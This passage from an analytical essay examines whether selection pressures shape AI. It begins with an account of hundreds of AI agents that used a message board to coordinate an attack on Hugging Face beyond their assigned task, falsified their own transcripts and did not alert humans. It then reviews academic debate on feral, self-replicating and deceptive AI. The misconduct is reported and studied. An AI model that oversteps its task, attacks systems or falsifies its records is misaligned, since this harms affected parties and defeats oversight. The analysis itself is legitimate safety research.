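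Hundreds of agents could not have independently found the same way in within a few hours, so the method must have spread by copying. But most of them seem to have reasoned for themselves, though often not very well, about whether to use it. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. The plan therefore spread because it looked promising, much as Singh argues customs do, but it never led the agents to what they were looking for.

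Agents also considered what other agents were doing. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Such refusals were rare, and none of the agents alerted a human.

Instruction may have mattered more when an agent had something to lose. Some experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's own chance of passing, and coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents willing to run them. The request spread even though it harmed the agents that accepted it. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment. When pressed to keep its promise, it apparently agreed, reasoning that the results would be valuable to many others.

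### Inventions that caught on

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that share a model and a problem may have the same idea independently, which can look like copying. Both independent invention and copying occurred with the board's mailboxes. On 9 July an agent made a folder where others could leave it messages and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within minutes, another agent had looked at it, written that it would adopt "this new convention" and made its own, which eventually held 124 items.

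A better-documented invention could spread further than an earlier one. At least three agents seem to have learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts before the appearance of the first version that others adopted. That version came with ready-made code, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may explain its success. However, they reconstructed the times and could have the order wrong. The case resembles Lewens's example of two inventors, in which the more outgoing one attracted all the attention. On 13 July, after some agents had impersonated others by mistake, one began to sign its messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, nineteen agents had published keys for checking signatures. The practice outlasted the agents that started it, because a later group that rediscovered the board also adopted it.

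Beliefs lasted when agents could not test them. The agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that memory had run short. Agents dropped it once others reported resets when memory was plentiful. The mistaken belief about the scorer was not corrected this way, because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer and could not report whether it had passed. Many agents may also have formed that belief separately, since it came from their reading of the paper that introduced ExploitGym.

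### One run and no neutral condition

These records are far better than Lopez's for tracing influence. The investigators could match many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which provides the kind of parentage data that the Price equation requires. For a practice such as signing messages, a researcher could count how many readers of each signed message adopted the practice and see how each reader changed it.

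The evidence still has gaps. The transcripts come only from agents that used the board, so they cannot show what similar agents did without it. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read millions of words, but they caught it making errors, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised the company for imposing restrictive terms. The decline in activity does not show that the plan was losing its appeal. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the board shut them down.

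Even complete records would not show how much of the plan's spread was due to selection. Suppose that 90% of these agents would have joined after learning only that a way in existed. Or suppose that 30% would have joined on that information alone, and another 60% joined because they saw hundreds of others taking part. The log would show 90% participation in both cases. In the first case, agents with the same model reached the same conclusion separately, and the board only gave them the information. In the second, agents joined partly because the plan was already popular, so a different project with a luckier start might have taken over the board instead. The events happened only once, so nobody can observe how often another project would have won.

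Spiral personas raise the same difficulty. A persona that appears in 100 accounts may have spread from one seed that people preferred to its rivals, or GPT-4o may have produced it 100 times independently. Lopez's cases include few of the seeds that failed, so they cannot show how much better the successful ones were.

Researchers could distinguish between the possible explanations for the attack by giving fresh copies of the model the same impossible task in a sealed simulation. Some copies would learn only about the way in, some would also see that others had joined, and some would receive an assignment. The investigators could not do this with the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but its copies made up only about 5% of the agents involved and might not behave like the rest.

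## Arguments about whether selection will shape AI

The attack on Hugging Face lasted days, and the spiral personas spread over months. People have had to rely mostly on analogies with biology to argue about whether selection will shape AI over many years. Much of the debate responds to a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

### Hendrycks's argument

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out the argument to criticise it, in *The Selfish Machine?* and a shorter essay, *The Selfish Machine*. The argument has six steps.

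1. AI systems vary. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek's models differ from one another.
2. Developers carry features over from one generation to the next, as from GPT-2 to GPT-3.
3. Some systems spread more than others, because companies and users drop the weaker ones.
4. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness are the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection therefore acts on AI.
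5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Animals help others mainly when the others are relatives or may return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between people and far more capable AI.
6. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, which will tend to be deceptive and to seek power.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they establish little. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variants come from or who or what selects among them, so dog breeding meets them as well as evolution in the wild does. The alarming conclusion depends on the last two steps.

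### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts with this minimal sense of natural selection but then draws a conclusion that follows only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals. Dog breeders, by contrast, have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which has made many breeds meek and obedient.

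They defined a domesticated population as one whose reproduction people control, and considered AI domesticated because people decided which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They added that domesticated populations are not necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs and an army might select AI for lethality.

Engineers also direct how AI systems vary, but Boudry and Friederich think the choice of which variants to keep matters more. Even if puppies differed only by chance, a breeder would still decide whether the breed became gentle or fierce by choosing which dogs to mate.

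Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not undermine this control. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers and regulators punished failures. Pan Am's security lapses before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But everyone can see a plane crash, whereas a customer may never discover that an AI system gave bad advice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can also fail in many more ways than a reactor or an aircraft, and that its developers understand it less well.

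They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous, provided that the systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on "evolvable AI" in PNAS. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the three researchers find it less reassuring.

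Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made the next generation harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control, according to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the article. Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control. His example shows that ability need not bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only play chess, however strong it becomes. A general system that misbehaves for any reason is harder to stop if it is good at getting around obstacles.

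The two sides also disagreed about who the breeder is when thousands of people can download a model and alter it. Müller and his co-authors thought this resembled ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replied that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that their different preferences should pull AI in different directions, as happened with dogs. His argument works where preferences differ, but nearly all buyers like a lower price and many platforms want users to stay longer, so independent choices can still push AI in the same direction.

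Another dispute concerned the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and his co-authors thought it was gradually becoming an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that people had chosen the coding tests that largely determined which agents reproduced. His objection would no longer apply if the agents also began to choose the tests.

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, published in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing it, but a system used a million times a day would fail about ten times daily.

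Boudry granted in *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, that this was probably true and carried some risk, but he noted that breeders had worked the same way for millennia. Breeding is a mixed precedent, since he and Friederich had mentioned bred potatoes that turned poisonous.

| | What they concede | What they maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | The self-replication seen in AI systems so far is not a consequence of evolution, and evolvable AI may be only at its first steps | These abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible, so regulators should act now |
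| Boudry | Some AI will plausibly go feral one day, by accident or malice, and would be very hard to eradicate | Current methods are not bringing that close, and feral AI would not end the world |

Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents, and both agree that an incomplete attempt to eradicate feral AI would favour the versions best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But the comparison with parasites may not hold, because parasites need their hosts and feral software might come to need people less.

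The remaining dispute is largely about timing, and neither side offers a measurement that would settle it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators define measurable thresholds and apply them to the whole system around a model, not just the model.

### The buyer who wants the cheapest agent

Suppose an office manager compares ten agents that process invoices and keeps the cheapest one that works. Developers copy what sells, so the manager has some influence over which agents reproduce. Boudry would presumably count this as breeding, since he also counts medieval farmers' decisions, which were often unconscious.

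But breeders steer only the traits they check. On the earlier bell-curve model, the cheapest of ten agents is on average 1.54 standard deviations cheaper than a typical one. If cheapness has a correlation of −0.3 with careful checking, that agent will also be about 0.46 standard deviations less careful on average. The manager who picks it does not intend this, just as Darwin's dog owners did not intend to alter their breed. The effect was much larger in the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, where accuracy fell to 10%.

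Which agents are selected depends largely on how the manager decides that an agent works. If the manager checks the invoices, the manager will reject a careless agent. If the manager relies on the agent's own report, an agent that claims success after failing will pass. The false report harms the buyer but in effect benefits the agent by keeping it in use, even if the agent has no desire to survive.

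Buyers therefore select deliberately on price, as a breeder would, but almost blindly on traits that nobody checks. This supports part of Hendrycks's sixth step, since ordinary purchases could favour careless or misleading agents. It does not show that purchases would favour power-seeking agents, which would require evidence that those agents are cheaper or look better to buyers.

Research on domestication also complicates the analogy. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write that people typically assume domestic species are those under human control, although such species arose from a wider range of interactions. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe a shift in the field from models of rapid, conscious domestication towards slow, unconscious ones. The friendliness of dogs is therefore weak evidence that anyone planned it.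 It may still offer some reassurance, because dogs that bit people probably did badly whether or not anyone had a plan. How far this applies to AI depends on whether people will notice harmful behaviour as reliably as they notice a bite.

A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so feral AI might stay fairly docile. However, software may change more abruptly, since one rewrite can replace all of an agent's instructions.

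### What selection would act on

When the manager's chosen agent spreads, several different things could be spreading with it.

| What people or systems copy | Where variation comes from | Who controls the copying |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Training and fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone who can download them |
| Instructions | People or models that rewrite them | Usually the agent's owner |
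| A persona | Users and models that retell or adapt it | Often nobody in particular |
| A company's methods | Its staff, and ideas from rivals | Managers, under pressure from customers, investors and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is a less useful explanation for AI because companies borrow so freely from one another that lines of descent become tangled. This is a good reason not to treat a whole model as the unit of selection. It is less of a problem if the unit is a single method, such as the gated layers that many developers adopted, because each company that borrows the method adds another copy.

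Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, examines a case in which the model is the unit. The paper asks which differences in the world a model must keep apart to predict text well. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next token and X the model's internal code for W. The lowest prediction error the model can reach is

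H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The H part is uncertainty that no model could remove. The I part is the extra error from giving different states the same code. Suppose a model uses the same code for an open shop and a closed one, and the two are equally likely. If the next word depends entirely on whether the shop is open in 1% of contexts and not at all in the rest, the shared code adds one bit of error in those contexts, or 0.01 bits on average across all contexts.

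If new models inherit their predecessors' codes with some variation, and models with lower error leave more successors, selection will favour lineages that separate the two states. Dalla Riva assumes these conditions and tests the theory on small laboratory models, so the results do not show that commercial models evolve this way. This selection does not favour a distinction that matters to users but makes no difference to the training text, though later training on other tasks can recover it.

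In the same framework, a prompt cannot make a model with fixed weights distinguish between states that its code merges. Selection among instructions can therefore use only the distinctions a model already makes, while selection among models can add new ones.

The choice of unit also affects Boudry's argument about deception. He argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. Even if this is true of the model, it may not be true of its instructions. If a prompt that makes an agent exaggerate its skills wins more contracts, and owners copy winning prompts, the prompt will spread while the weights stay the same. Similarly, OpenAI chose the models that attacked Hugging Face, but no person chose which practices the agents copied from one another, so those practices could be feral even if the models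 were domesticated.

### Screening for bad intentions

If a sincere persona can carry a harmful pattern, as in Douglas's account of personas, a check for bad intentions will miss that pattern. Selection can then favour whichever sincere, benign-seeming patterns replicate well. Müller and his co-authors raised the related concern that companies may select for docility while platforms later select for engagement or for getting past filters.

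Suppose 1% of the patterns that pass a screen spread 10% faster per round than the others. After t rounds, their share of the total is

0.01 × 1.1ᵗ / (0.01 × 1.1ᵗ + 0.99).

After 50 rounds, 1.1ᵗ is about 117 and the share is about 54%. This calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that every copy keeps it, that no new patterns arrive and that nobody screens again. It also assumes a population large enough that the fast patterns don't die out by chance at the start. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

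| Version of the example | Share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| As stated | 54% |
| The advantage is 5% | 10% |
| The advantage ends after 25 rounds | 10% |
| 5% of the fast patterns' copies lose the advantage | 8% |
| 10% of the fast patterns' copies lose the advantage | 0.6% |

Transmission therefore has to be quite faithful. If more than about 9% of copies lose the advantage, the fast patterns become rarer.

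The example does not imply that the fast-spreading patterns are harmful, since a pattern may spread because it is useful. The argument is worrying only if the traits that help a pattern spread also tend to cause damage that the screen misses. The screen may still be worthwhile, because without it malicious patterns might have spread faster than any of these.

Testers could also measure replication directly by releasing patterns into a sealed population of agents and counting the copies. A short test might miss the problem, because after ten rounds the fast patterns would still make up only 2.6% of the total. Testers would need to track the growth of individual patterns and examine the fastest-growing ones, whatever they appear intended to do.

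### Pope on humanity's rapid rise

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes capable across many fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. They often cite human history, in which biological evolution slowly built a brain whose abilities then grew explosively. Quintin Pope rejects this use of the precedent in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*

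In most species, he argues, nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only genetic changes accumulate. Human culture let some learning survive. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even without a sudden improvement in brains.

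The figure is very rough, because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of genetic change, and the fraction that culture keeps is a guess. But on Pope's assumptions, that fraction would have to fall below about one in a billion before culture lost its lead. Transmission is central to his explanation, but this doesn't settle how much selection contributed, since people can pass on what they worked out as well as what they found by accident.

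Pope sees no comparable waste of learning in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than searching over millions of short-lived ones. He thinks AI could still improve quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans.

Pope's argument is about training, but populations of agents may have a bottleneck of their own. An agent that loses what it learned when its task ends is in much the same position as the animals in Pope's argument. The message board in July 2026 let agents pass some of their discoveries on to others. How much a message board like this adds depends on whether agents learn things that the next model would not have learned in training anyway.

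### Which model should guide safety work

*Intelligence or Evolution?* discusses whether the future will be shaped by what capable agents want or by what selective forces favour. The essay counts markets and other competition as evolution. Researchers who expect intelligence to dominate might study how agents form goals and how to align a single AI. Those who expect evolution to dominate might study bargaining, game theory, cultural evolution and governance. The essay expresses high uncertainty about which explanation is better.

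A commenter objected that selection and planning are hard to separate when some people want an outcome, others oppose it and it happens. The author suggested dividing the credit with the Shapley value, but the earlier workshop example shows that this is only one of several defensible divisions. The author's suggestion to check whether the same group keeps getting its way seems more useful. Planning is the better explanation if the group succeeds with many different aims and anticipates its opponents, but selection may explain more of the outcome if the group succeeds only when its aim is also profitable or popular.

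Safety researchers can use different frameworks for different problems. A developer can work on the goals of a model it trains, but when users copy a persona between several companies' models, researchers need some way to track and limit its spread.

### Whether planning would replace selection

Boudry and Friederich think blind selection will probably matter less as intelligence increases. People have already brought much of animal breeding, law and language under deliberate control, and an AI far more capable than humans would have little reason to submit to blind evolution because it could design its own improvements.

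A commenter on *Intelligence or Evolution?* added that such an AI could prevent unwanted variation using few resources. It would lose a great deal if its copies drifted towards other goals, so it would use error-correcting codes. In a simple code, a computer stores each bit three times and takes the majority. If each stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Practical codes need much less extra storage than this.

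Someone replied that these codes protect stored data but don't guarantee that an AI's goals stay stable when it changes how it reasons. The commenter thought an AI would take that risk at most a few times, before it spread widely. That may be so, but it assumes the AI can tell whether a redesign has preserved its goals.

Faithful copying also does not prevent selection between rival systems. Suppose three advanced AI systems copy themselves perfectly and compete for the same computers. Each may plan every move, but none controls which one survives. With only three variants, selection could do little after the first contest unless the systems redesigned themselves. If they did so to keep up with one another, competition could push all three towards traits that none would have chosen alone. To prevent this, they would need an agreement that each could verify and that would hold even when one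 of them stood to gain by breaking it.
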